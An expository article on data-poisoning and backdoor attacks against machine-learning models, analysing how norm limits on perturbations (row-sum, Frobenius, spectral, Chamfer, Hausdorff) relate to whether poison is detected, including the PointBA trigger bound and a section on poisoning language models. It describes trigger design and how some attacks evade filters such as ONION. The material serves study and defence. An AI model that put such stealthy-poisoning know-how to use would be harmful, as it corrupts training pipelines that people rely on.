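# Norm bounds on poisoned training data and what they show about detection

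## Poisoned data, clean data and the meaning of detection

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier, for instance, learns from many thousands of samples, each an image with a label that names its class. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the labels, so anyone who controls some of the samples can influence the model without direct access to it. This is a real risk for datasets collected from the web. *SAGE* (2026) cites work showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of the image collection LAION-400M just by buying expired web domains that the collection indexes.

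Attackers who alter samples usually want the changes to go unnoticed. Many measure how far each altered sample is from its original, keep that distance small, and cite it as a reason to expect that the poison will escape detection. They measure the distance with a norm, a function that assigns a single size to a vector or matrix. How well a small distance supports their expectation depends on what the norm leaves out and on who or what does the detecting.

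### Aims and labels

Poisoners have three main aims. The crudest is a general loss of accuracy, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an availability attack and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) calls indiscriminate poisoning. In an early example, researchers added junk mail containing long runs of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data, and the retrained filter rejected more legitimate messages. A targeted attack aims to cause one or a few wrong predictions, on inputs the attacker has picked, without changing overall accuracy. A backdoor attack trains the model to output the attacker's chosen class when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the chosen class.

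An availability attack usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, as NIST points out, because its purpose is to lower accuracy, but a backdoor may not. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a simple classifier trained on data in which the attacker has poisoned a fraction π of one class, and proves that accuracy on clean inputs changes only by a term of order π². This change is very small when π is small, so a defender who watches only accuracy will learn little.

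Attackers also differ in whether they change labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses "dirty-label" for attacks that do, which others call "poison-label". For example, the attacker puts a trigger on a picture of a dog and relabels it "cat". A clean-label attack leaves the label correct and changes only the content. Some attackers have to work this way because they don't control the labels. People can submit malicious files to a threat-intelligence service, for instance, but antivirus software labels them. Leaving the labels correct can make an attack less successful. In *PointBA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers of 3D point clouds, which are sets of points in space such as a laser scanner produces. Their poison-label attack succeeded over 95% of the time and their clean-label attack around 50%.

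### Altering a sample and injecting a new one

An attacker can poison a dataset by altering existing samples or by injecting new ones. An altered sample's clean counterpart is the unaltered original, and the distance between the two has a clear meaning. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) study injection in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. Their attacker adds a batch of new samples, which have no counterparts in the clean dataset, and chooses their feature values to do the most damage.

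Substitution is an intermediate case. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, distinguish an attacker who may modify a limited number of samples, each within a fixed distance of its original, from one who may replace the same number with arbitrary samples. Substitution keeps the dataset the same size, and one can still subtract the old sample from the new, but the difference only measures how unlike two unrelated samples are. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) rules out insertion and deletion, so every sample has a counterpart to compare it with.

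The deviation of an injected sample has to be measured from a different starting point. One option is the class centre, the average of the clean samples with the same label. Genuine samples also lie some way from their centre, so the distance must be compared with the spread of the class. A second option is the nearest clean neighbour; *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attackers who keep each poisoned sample close to a clean one of the same class. A third is to measure how probable the sample is under the distribution of the clean data. Seddik and Seddik move towards this by expressing the size of a trigger in units of the noise within a class. A shift of 1 is ten standard deviations along a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only half a standard deviation along a feature with a standard deviation of 2.

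Each of these references requires some data the defender can trust. If the defender computes the centre from poisoned samples, the centre moves too. *SAGE* deals with this by comparing training data with a set of verified examples.

### The perturbation matrix

When poisoned samples have clean counterparts, a single matrix can record all the attacker's changes. Let X be the clean dataset, with one row per sample and one column per feature, and let X′ be the poisoned dataset, with its rows in the same order. The perturbation matrix is Δ = X′ − X. Here is an invented dataset of five samples and two features, in which the attacker has altered samples 2 and 4.

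| Sample | Clean features | Poisoned features | Row of Δ | Length of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5) | (2, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (4.3, 1.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 7) | (1.6, 7.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| 5 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The count k is the number of nonzero rows of Δ, here 2. The last column gives the Euclidean length of each row, which for sample 2 is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The radius r is the largest length allowed for any row. The longest row has length 1.0, so this attack is within a limit of r = 1.0 but exceeds a limit of 0.9. Together, k and r limit the total movement. With k = 2 and r = 1.0, the lengths can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 1.5.

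Seddik and Seddik use a closely related pair to describe what an attack requires. They link the poisoned fraction to "statistical stealth" and the strength of the trigger to its visibility, and show that an attacker can trade one for the other. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, using a hundredth as many poisoned samples requires a trigger ten times stronger. If the model learns its features, as modern networks do, the required strength grows only with the fourth root of the reduction in samples, so a trigger about three times stronger is enough.

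Δ contains only features, not labels. An attacker who flips labels and leaves the features alone produces a Δ of all zeros, with k = 0, and may still do serious harm. Sosnin and colleagues therefore give their bounded attacker separate allowances for features and labels. The attack is pure label-flipping when the feature allowance is zero, and clean-label when the label allowance is zero. Δ records every change a clean-label attacker makes to the data, but only the feature changes a poison-label attacker makes.

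The same notation applies within a single sample. Li and colleagues write a cloud of n points as an n × 3 matrix, with one row of coordinates per point. In the difference between the poisoned and clean clouds, k is the number of points that changed and r is the furthest that any one point may move. Their attack poisons a small share of the training clouds, typically 5%, and one version replaces at most 5% of the points in each poisoned cloud with points from a small object such as a ball. With 10,000 training clouds of 1,024 points each, for example, k would be 500 samples for the dataset and at most 51 points for each poisoned cloud.

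The radius also changes with the level. If 51 points each move by 0.1, the whole cloud, treated as one row of the dataset matrix, moves by 0.1 × √51, or about 0.71. The other trigger in *PointBA* is a slight rotation of the entire cloud. A 5° rotation moves a point one unit from the axis by less than 0.09, but it moves nearly every point, so the number of altered points in the cloud is close to n even though the dataset has gained only one altered sample. Interpreting a value of k or r therefore requires knowing what a row represents.

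### From a small deviation to a missed attack

Li and colleagues bound the deviation of their poisoned clouds in the hope that the poison "will not be detected easily". Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The deviation is small: no row of Δ is longer than r, and perhaps k is small as well.
2. So the poisoned data resemble clean data.
3. So a detector will miss them.

Li and colleagues treat this as a design aim and do not claim to have proved it. Other attackers claim less. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) caps the change to any pixel "to ensure visual imperceptibility", and *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) likewise pairs "imperceptible" with a cap on every coordinate. "Imperceptible" means that a person looking at the sample would not notice the change. "Undetectable" is stronger and means here that a stated test cannot distinguish the poisoned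 data from clean data better than chance, or by more than a stated margin.

How closely a poisoned image resembles the original depends on the measure. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers and found that a small patch can count as a small change under norms that add up the change over the whole image, but as a large one under the norm that takes the largest change to any pixel. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, note that a photograph with a faint reflection across it can look close to the original even though its summed pixel change is large.

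Another problem arises whichever norm is used. The attacker has X and can compute Δ, but the defender normally has only X′. A detector can therefore test only whether X′ has the properties that clean data should have, not whether Δ is small. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a dog with another ordinary photograph of a dog, the row of Δ is very large, but the new dataset is unremarkable. So a large deviation does not ensure detection. Whether a small one prevents it depends on which kind of detector is meant in the last step of the argument. There are at least four kinds: a person, a filter on single samples, a statistical test on the whole dataset, and a test that uses the trained model.

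A person inspects samples one by one, often with their labels. The argument is most natural here, because a person cannot see a change when r is small enough. A wrong label can still give the sample away, which is why *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), on systems that interpret speech, judges clean-label poison harder for a human curator to detect. Point clouds are hard for a curator to inspect in any case, because they are sparse and irregular even when clean.

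A single-sample filter scores each sample, for example by its distance from its neighbours, and discards those beyond a threshold. Paudice and colleagues tried such filters on attacks designed to do the greatest damage to a linear classifier. The attacks were limited only by the permitted range of each feature, and their samples landed so far from the genuine ones that the filters removed much of the harm. Label flips did less damage to an unprotected model but were much harder to filter out. This is decent evidence for a modest version of the argument, that a distance filter easily catches poison made without regard to distance but has more difficulty catching poison that keeps genuine features.

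A statistical test on the whole dataset pools the samples, so it can detect shifts that are too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker raises it by 0.1 in half of 10,000 samples. No single value looks odd, but the average rises by 0.05, which is five times its standard error, and a defender who knows the clean average will notice. If the attacker had altered only 500 samples, with the same radius, the average would have risen by 0.005, well within chance. NIST similarly observes that, in practice, methods that clean training data do better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it.

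The trained model gives the defender more evidence to examine. A network converts each input into an internal representation before it picks a class, and a backdoored network has learned to recognise the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum explain that images with the trigger tend to form a dense cluster in that representation, which defenders can search for. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what they will find. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in the internal representation than attacks with a plainly visible patch. Tajalli and colleagues rate imperceptible triggers as low in traces on the input, mixed in the representation, and mixed to high in the parameters. Clean-label attacks show nearly the opposite pattern, with large traces on the input and small ones in the parameters. These ratings are qualitative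 and compare attackers with different degrees of access, so they do not rank the attacks. They do show that small pixel changes alone are not grounds for concluding that a model will pass inspection.

Lukas and Kerschbaum define undetectability precisely for this kind of detector. They train one model on poisoned data and another on the same amount of clean data, flip a coin to decide which model the detector receives, and give the detector a small set of trusted samples. Guessing would be right half the time, so if the detector does no better, the attack is undetectable by that detector with that much trusted data. This limit is necessary because, as Tajalli and colleagues argue, no finite set of checks can cover every possible way of looking for a backdoor.

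### Detection and neutralisation

A defender can also neutralise poisoned data without detecting it. For example, a training pipeline that routinely rotates every point cloud at random may disable a rotation trigger that nobody suspected. *Mendata* (2023), a framework for purifying manipulated training data, is another such defence. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) separates methods that remove suspicious samples before training from methods that weaken the effect of poison during training or restore benign behaviour in the finished model.

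Lukas and Kerschbaum score neutralisation in a separate game. The defender may clean the data, train, and then repair the model with a little trusted data, and the score is the final model's accuracy on clean inputs minus the attack success rate. Their own repair method removed every backdoor they tried on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set and losing at most two percentage points of accuracy. They also found that adding more poisoned samples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Methods that did well at detection did not always do well at repair, or the reverse. In larger models, their detectors often detected a backdoor but could not reconstruct its trigger well enough to repair the model. In smaller models, the older detector Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but when it found one, it reconstructed the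 trigger accurately.

A fall in the attack success rate after preprocessing is not evidence that the poisoned data was detected. Conversely, a detector that finds nothing may not have missed much, because a failed attack leaves little to detect. Adap-Patch, one of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured, is designed to hide its samples in the model's internal representation. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, it succeeded on 92.2% of triggered images in CIFAR-10. The same poisoning rate gave a success rate of only 0.26% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, so that model had almost no working backdoor for a detector to find.

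## Norms that measure the deviation

A small colour image contributes a row of thousands of numbers to Δ. An attacker who commits to keeping that row small needs a single number to measure its size. Several norms provide one, and a row that is smaller than another under one norm can be larger under a different norm.

### The size of one row

A row is δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), where d is the number of features. The simplest measure is the number of nonzero entries, ‖δ‖₀. The Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the radius r limits this length. The third measure, ‖δ‖_∞, is the largest absolute change in any single feature. For the row (0.3, 0.4) in the invented dataset above, the three values are 2, 0.5 and 0.4.

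The number of changed entries is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change doubles its norm but does not affect how many entries changed. The count is still useful for triggers such as a small patch, which change a few pixels by a lot.

A limit on one measure implies a limit on another. If s entries change and none changes by more than ε, the squared changes add up to at most sε², so the Euclidean length is at most √s·ε. Since s cannot exceed d, a cap of ε on every entry caps the Euclidean length at √d·ε. Conversely, no entry can be larger than the Euclidean length of its row.

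These conversions can be very loose when d is large. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), a common cap on the change to each value is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Switching one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which moves the image by √3, or about 1.73. The two distances are nearly equal, but the largest change to any value is about 0.03 in the first case and 1 in the second.

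The Euclidean shift allowed by a fixed cap on each pixel also grows with the size of the image. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the same cap of 8/255 permits a shift of about 12.2, so a Euclidean limit from one dataset must be adjusted for d before it is applied to another. None of the three measures depends on where the changes are. A white square in the corner of a black image has the same norms as an equal number of white pixels scattered across the image, although the two look quite different to a person and have quite different effects on a neural network.

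### The size of the whole matrix

Let ℓᵢ be the Euclidean length of row i of Δ, and let n be the number of rows. This section uses four norms of the whole matrix. The last column gives their values for the invented dataset, where the two altered rows have lengths 0.5 and 1.0.

| Norm | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Row-sum norm | ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ | 1.5 |
| Frobenius norm | √(ℓ₁² + … + ℓₙ²) | 1.12 |
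| Spectral norm | largest ‖Δu‖₂ over all vectors u of length one | 1.12 |
| Largest row | the greatest ℓᵢ | 1.0 |

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the Frobenius norm as the matrix counterpart of Euclidean length. It equals the Euclidean length of the vector formed by joining all the matrix's rows end to end.

The spectral norm measures the largest combined movement of the samples along any single direction in feature space. If the vector u has length one, δᵢ·u is the distance that sample i moved along u. Squaring these distances, adding them over all samples and taking the square root gives ‖Δu‖₂, and the spectral norm is the largest value this can take for any u. In the invented dataset, both altered samples moved in the direction (0.6, 0.8), one by 0.5 and the other by 1.0, so this direction captures all the movement and the spectral norm equals the Frobenius norm.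 If sample 4 had instead moved by (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to sample 2, the row lengths and the other three norms would be unchanged, but the spectral norm would fall to 1.0.

The names of these norms vary between fields. Li and colleagues use the row-sum norm for point clouds without naming it. *Revisiting L21-norm Robustness with Vector Outlier Regularization* (2017) calls it the L₂,₁ norm, while *A Unified Matrix Factorization Framework for Classical and Robust Clustering* (2025) stores samples as columns, adds up the column lengths and writes ℓ₁,₂. The "maximum absolute row sum norm" in textbooks such as *Numerical Matrix Decomposition* (2021) is a different norm, which adds the absolute entries within each row and keeps the largest total. For the invented dataset, that total is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. *The two-to-infinity norm and singular subspace geometry with applications to high-dimensional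 statistics* (2017) studies the largest row length under the name two-to-infinity norm.

The row-sum and Frobenius norms differ mainly in that the Frobenius norm squares the row lengths. Doubling a row's length doubles its contribution to the row-sum norm but quadruples its contribution to the sum of squares inside the Frobenius norm. Statisticians use this difference when they fit models to data with outliers. *Revisiting L21-norm Robustness with Vector Outlier Regularization* illustrates it on two toy datasets of ten samples each, with two outliers that differ between the datasets. Fits that minimised squared errors changed a good deal with the outliers, while fits that minimised the sum of unsquared lengths were the same on both datasets.

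The row-sum norm's tolerance for large individual deviations helps statisticians, but it also helps attackers. A row-sum limit that allows 50 samples to move by 1 each also allows a single sample to move by 50. The smallest Frobenius limit that allows the same 50 moves is √50, or about 7.07, so a single sample could move by at most that distance.

### What the count and radius imply

An attacker who alters k samples, each by at most r, has limited all four norms. The row-sum norm has k nonzero terms, none larger than r, so

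row-sum norm = Σ ℓᵢ ≤ k·r.

The Frobenius norm has k nonzero squares, none larger than r², so

Frobenius norm = √(Σ ℓᵢ²) ≤ √(k·r²) = √k·r.

Both hold with equality when every altered sample uses its full allowance.

The spectral norm can never exceed the Frobenius norm. No sample can move further along a direction u than it moved in total, so |δᵢ·u| ≤ ℓᵢ. Squaring and adding gives

‖Δu‖₂² = Σ (δᵢ·u)² ≤ Σ ℓᵢ²,

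and since this is true of every u, it is true of the one that gives the spectral norm. The spectral norm is also at least as large as the largest row, as one can see by pointing u along that row. Finally, the Frobenius norm is at most the row-sum norm, because squaring a sum of lengths gives all the squared lengths plus some cross terms that are never negative. In order of size:

largest row ≤ spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ row-sum norm.

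The row-sum bound grows in proportion to the number of moved samples, while the Frobenius bound grows with the square root of that number, so attacks with the same total movement can have different Frobenius norms. For example, moving 50 samples by 1 each and moving 1,000 samples by 0.05 each both give a total movement of 50, but the Frobenius norm is about 7.1 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

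| | 50 rows moved by 1 | 1,000 rows moved by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Row-sum norm | 50 | 50 |
| Frobenius norm | √50 ≈ 7.07 | √2.5 ≈ 1.58 |
| Largest row | 1 | 0.05 |

The row-sum norm is the same for both attacks, but the first has a Frobenius norm more than four times that of the second, and its largest row is twenty times as long. A hypothetical filter that checked each sample separately and could detect any shift above 0.5 would flag all 50 altered samples in the first dataset and none of the 1,000 in the second.

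The row-sum norm does have a direct statistical meaning, because dividing it by n gives an upper bound on how far the average of the dataset can move. The average moves by the sum of the rows of Δ divided by n, and the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths. In a dataset of 10,000 samples, either of the two attacks can move the average by at most 0.005, and reaches that maximum only if all its rows point the same way.

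For some models, √k·r is closer than k·r to what the attacker needs. In Seddik and Seddik's trade-off for models with fixed internal features, using a hundredth as many poisoned samples with a trigger ten times as strong leaves √k·r unchanged and cuts k·r to a tenth. If the attacker adds the same trigger to every poisoned sample, the two versions of the attack have the same Frobenius norm, but the one with fewer samples has a much smaller row-sum norm. An attacker who reported only the row-sum norm could therefore make a backdoor look ten times smaller by concentrating it in fewer samples.

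### Shared and separate directions

Row lengths do not measure direction. Suppose an attacker alters 500 images of 3,072 values each, moving each one by a distance of exactly 1. The row-sum norm is 500, the largest row length is 1, and the Frobenius norm is √500, or about 22.4, whichever way the images moved.

In one version of the attack, each of the 500 altered images receives the same additive trigger v, a vector of length one. If u = v, each of these images moves by 1 along u, so the spectral norm is √(500 × 1²), or 22.4, the same as the Frobenius norm. Δ is a column of ones and zeros, with ones marking the altered rows, multiplied by the row v. *S-estimation in Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices* (2022) gives the Frobenius norm of such a product as the product of the two vectors' lengths, here √500 × 1.

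In another version, the attacker computes a separate change for each image, and the 500 changes are mutually orthogonal, meaning that each is at right angles to all the others. If a direction u coincides with one of the changes, it captures a movement of 1 from that image and nothing from the rest. If u points between several changes, it captures only part of each, and the squares of those parts add up to at most 1. The spectral norm is therefore 1. It cannot be lower, because *S-estimation in Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices* also states that the Frobenius norm is at most √min(k, d) times the spectral norm, and 22.4 / √500 is 1.

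Real changes are seldom exactly orthogonal, but the spectral norm can stay small without that. For 500 random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, random matrix theory gives a spectral norm of about 1.4, far below 22.4.

Both versions have k = 500 and r = 1. No limit on the count, the radius or any other function of the row lengths can distinguish them, even though only the first changes all 500 samples in the same way. This difference matters for detectors that look for a shared direction in the poisoned data.

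The spectral norm also can't show whether the changes cancel out. If the attacker adds v to 250 images and subtracts it from the other 250, the spectral norm is still 22.4 because squaring removes the signs, but the changes cancel exactly in the average. A large spectral norm therefore shows that the images moved along a shared axis, but not necessarily that their average shifted.

When data has few features, changes to different points have fewer separate directions to take. The points in a 3D cloud have only three coordinates, so the spectral norm of a change to the cloud is at least the Frobenius norm divided by √3. If 500 points in a cloud each moved by 1, the spectral norm would be at least about 12.9.

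### Distances between point clouds

Every norm so far compares row i of the poisoned data with row i of the clean data. That is reasonable for samples in a dataset, but it may not be for points in a cloud, because a cloud is an unordered set and its row order is arbitrary. For example, if a cloud has points at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), swapping the two rows leaves the shape identical, but each row of Δ has length 1 and the row-sum norm is 2. If two clouds have different numbers of points, one cannot be subtracted from the other.

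The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances avoid the problem by pairing each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, so both are zero for the swapped cloud. For a point a and a cloud B, let d(a, B) be the distance from a to the closest point of B. The Chamfer distance from cloud A to cloud B is the average of d(a, B), or often of its square, over all the points of A. Many authors also compute it from B to A and add or average the two. The Hausdorff distance is the largest nearest-neighbour distance in either direction.

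The Chamfer distance can depend greatly on its direction. Suppose an attacker moves all the points in one leg of a chair onto points in the seat. Every point in the altered cloud then coincides with a clean point, so the distance from altered to clean is zero, although the chair has lost a leg. Only the distance from clean to altered is above zero, because the points in the clean leg no longer have matches in the altered cloud.

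When the attacker knows which clean point each altered point came from, the matrix norms limit both the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances. Each altered point lies ℓᵢ from its original, so its nearest clean neighbour is at most ℓᵢ away, and the same holds in reverse. The Hausdorff distance is therefore at most the largest row length ℓᵢ, and the squared version of the Chamfer distance, in either direction, is at most the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of points. Moving 51 of 1,024 points by 0.1 gives a Hausdorff distance of up to 0.1 and a squared Chamfer distance of up to 0.0005. Moving all 1,024 points by 0.03 gives up to 0.03 and 0.0009. If both attacks reach these limits, the first has the larger Hausdorff distance but the smaller squared Chamfer distance.

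The same reversal occurs with real attacks. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3DHacker*, measured attacks on trained classifiers. These attacks are not poisoning, since they alter a cloud at test time to cause a wrong answer, but the distances work in the same way. The researchers took 250 objects from ModelNet40, a standard collection of 3D shapes, sampled 1,024 points from each and scaled them to fit a ball of radius one. Every attack in the comparison succeeded on every cloud. These are some of the results against PointNet, an early neural network for point clouds:

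| Attack | Hausdorff | Chamfer | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-ADV | 0.0105 | 0.0003 | 0.5506 |
| 3DHacker | 0.0136 | 0.0017 | 0.8561 |
| SI-Adv, with full access to the model | 0.0204 | 0.0002 | 0.7614 |
| SI-Adv, with access to output scores only | 0.0431 | 0.0003 | 0.9351 |
| FGSM | 0.1853 | 0.1326 | 0.7936 |

3DHacker is a smaller attack than either version of SI-Adv by Hausdorff distance, but more than five times as large as either by Chamfer distance. Tao and colleagues explain that 3DHacker moves every point a little, which raises the average distance, whereas SI-Adv moves few points and leaves most of the distances at zero. Euclidean distance, which treats the whole cloud as one vector, gives a third order. By that measure, the crude attack FGSM is smaller than 3DHacker, even though its Hausdorff distance is nearly fourteen times as large. 3D-ADV is smaller than 3DHacker by all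 three measures.

Comparing attacks within a column is safer than comparing values across columns. AdvPC, another attack in the same comparison, has a Chamfer value of 0.0697 and a Hausdorff value of 0.0343. Chamfer is an average and Hausdorff is a maximum. An average cannot exceed the maximum of the same distances, so the two columns must follow different conventions.

Tao and colleagues suggest that a low Hausdorff distance may help an attack get past defences that detect outliers. They tested this with statistical outlier removal, which deletes points unusually far from their neighbours, and the evidence is mixed. With this defence in place, 3DHacker fooled PointNet on 90.4% of clouds and the score-based SI-Adv fooled it on 89.7%. The gap was much wider against DGCNN, a network that links each point to its neighbours, where 3DHacker succeeded on 85.4% and SI-Adv on 72.0%. Against a third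 network, SimpleView, SI-Adv did slightly better than 3DHacker, at 95.2% to 93.6%, even though its Hausdorff distance was more than four times as large.

### Text

Text does not consist of numbers, as images and point clouds do, so its nearest equivalent of a norm is an edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one passage into another. Edit distance is a poor guide to what a reader will notice. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) examined 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and concluded that no single metric can define how stealthy a poisoned input is. In their example, inserting the word "no" is about as small as an edit can be, but it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. This also undermines the usual argument for clean-label poison, which is that a person who cannot see a change would still give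 the sample the same label.

Large edits can be harder to notice than small ones. Early attacks inserted a meaningless string such as "cf", which adds only one word but stands out. Later ones rewrote whole sentences so that their grammatical structure served as the trigger, which changes many words but may still read naturally. The most widely tested defence in the review, ONION, removes words whose deletion makes a text more fluent. Nearly all the attacks tested against it remained effective. Some evaded it by using syntax or style as the trigger, which leaves no single odd word to delete.

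Researchers who attack language models therefore tend to judge poisoned text by its fluency and grammar, and by whether it keeps its meaning. Fendley and colleagues give a general formula for this, which averages a chosen function that scores how natural each poisoned input is, from 0 to 1. A defender could compute this score too because, unlike a norm of Δ, it doesn't require the clean version of the text. But the score depends heavily on the function chosen, and a good average can hide a few very clumsy samples.

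The word "stealthiness" causes confusion in this literature. Fendley and colleagues found that some authors use it for poison that is hard to detect and others for poisoning only a small fraction of the data. The second meaning is a limit on k, so an attack can satisfy it with text that any reader would find strange.

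## A bound for triggers in 3D point clouds

Many attackers simply cap the change to each sample, but in *PointBA*, Li and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far their triggers can move a point cloud, using the row-sum norm. Backdoors in 3D data were new at the time. Li and colleagues believed theirs was the first, although *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) describes another from the same year, whose trigger is a small cluster of inserted points.

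### The trigger function

A single formula covers both of the triggers in *PointBA*. If X is the n × 3 matrix of a clean cloud, the poisoned version is

G(X) = (I − Diag(δ))XA + Diag(δ)B.

A is a 3 × 3 matrix that transforms every point in the same way, for instance by rotating it. B is an n × 3 matrix whose rows are points on an added object. Here δ is a list of n zeros and ones, whereas in the previous section it stood for a row of Δ. Diag(δ) is the n × n matrix with that list on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.

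Multiplying a cloud by Diag(δ) keeps the rows where δ is 1 and sets the others to zero, while I − Diag(δ) does the reverse. So A transforms each point whose entry in δ is 0, and the corresponding row of B replaces each point whose entry is 1. The poisoned cloud still has n points, and ‖δ‖₁, the sum of the entries of δ, is the number of replaced points.

For the rotation trigger, δ is all zeros and A is a rotation of a few degrees about the z-axis, so the formula reduces to G(X) = XA. Datasets of 3D objects usually store them in a common alignment, so a network can learn to recognize a slight turn. Point cloud networks were already known to be sensitive to orientation. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) fooled trained classifiers more than 95% of the time with rotations of less than 3° combined with a slight distortion.

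For the ball trigger, A is the identity, so most points stay where they are, and δ selects at most 5% of the points at random to be replaced by points on a small ball. (Li and colleagues write A = 0 in one description of this trigger, which must be a slip, since it would collapse the rest of the cloud onto the origin.) The idea is that scanners often record one object close to another, so a stray ball beside a chair need not look suspicious.

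### The derivation

The aim is to limit the row-sum norm, written ‖·‖, of the perturbation matrix G(X) − X for one cloud. Let x_j and B_j be the j-th points of X and B, as column vectors, and let σ(M) be the spectral norm of a matrix M.

1. Expanding the formula gives G(X) − X = XA − Diag(δ)XA + Diag(δ)B − X.

2. Grouping the terms gives G(X) − X = X(A − I) + Diag(δ)(B − XA). The matrix X(A − I) contains the movement that A causes at every point. The matrix Diag(δ)(B − XA) contains the extra jump, for replaced points only, from the transformed position to the new one.

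3. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so ‖G(X) − X‖ ≤ ‖X(A − I)‖ + ‖Diag(δ)(B − XA)‖.

4. Row j of X(A − I), turned into a column, is (Aᵀ − I)x_j. By the definition of the spectral norm, this row has length at most σ(Aᵀ − I) times the length of x_j. Adding up all the rows gives at most σ(Aᵀ − I)·‖X‖.

5. Row j of Diag(δ)(B − XA) is zero unless the attacker replaced point j. In that case its length is the distance from B_j to Aᵀx_j. If r is the largest such distance, the rows add up to at most r·‖δ‖₁.

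Putting the last three steps together,

‖G(X) − X‖ ≤ σ(Aᵀ − I)·‖X‖ + r·‖δ‖₁.

Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control the deviation through three quantities: the transformation A, the number of replaced points, and the largest distance r between an added point and the point it replaces. For the ball trigger, A = I, so the rotation term is zero and the familiar limit of k·r remains. When A is a rotation, r differs slightly in meaning from the radius defined earlier, because it is measured from a point's rotated position rather than its original one.

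### The two triggers on one scale

If a cloud has 1,024 points, the number Li and colleagues use, and the points' mean distance from the origin is 0.9, then ‖X‖ is 1,024 × 0.9 = 921.6.

When A is a rotation by angle θ, the spectral norm σ(Aᵀ − I) is 2 sin(θ/2). This is the straight-line distance that the rotation moves a point one unit from the axis, and no point at distance 1 from the origin moves further. *Some sharp norm estimates in the subspace perturbation problem* gives the same formula for a much wider class of operators. For a 10° rotation, σ is 2 sin 5°, or about 0.174, and the bound is about 161.

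The spectral norm gives a tighter limit here than the Frobenius norm. *How far are two symmetric matrices from commuting?* (2025) gives the Frobenius distance between two rotations as 2√2 sin(θ/2), which is √2 times the spectral distance. Using the Frobenius distance in step 4 would give a limit of about 227, which is still valid.

The ball trigger replaces 5% of the 1,024 points, which is 51 points when rounded down. With r = 1, this moves the cloud by at most 51. The table also includes two other cases that Li and colleagues tried, a single-point trigger and a ball combined with a rotation of up to 25°.

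| Change to the cloud | Rotation term | Replacement term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° rotation | 161 | 0 | 161 |
| 51 points replaced, r = 1 | 0 | 51 | 51 |
| 1 point replaced, r = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25° rotation, 51 points replaced, r = 1 | 399 | 51 | 450 |

The inequality is useful to an attacker because it puts two different kinds of trigger on the same scale. A rotation moves every point a little and is naturally measured by its angle, while a ball moves a few points a long way and is naturally measured by a count and a distance. The bound converts both into total distance moved, so a single limit can cover either trigger or a mixture. On this scale, replacing 51 points with r = 1 is equivalent to a rotation of about 3.2°. The attacker can also compute the bound in advance without access to the model, and it holds for every cloud with the same ‖X‖.

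### Looseness, origin and pairing

The true deviation can be well below the bound. A rotation moves a point in proportion to its distance from the axis, but the bound uses its distance from the origin, which is usually greater. For example, the point (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 1 unit from the origin but only 0.6 from the z-axis, so a 10° rotation about that axis moves it by 0.105, while the bound gives 0.174. A point on the axis doesn't move. When the attacker uses both triggers together, the bound also includes two terms for each replaced point, one for a rotation that the replacement makes irrelevant and one for the move to the ball.

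Even the exact deviation can overstate the change in shape. If a round vase turns by 10° about its own axis, nearly every row of Δ is nonzero, but the new points lie on the same surface as the old ones. Someone who saw only the turned vase could not tell that it had moved.

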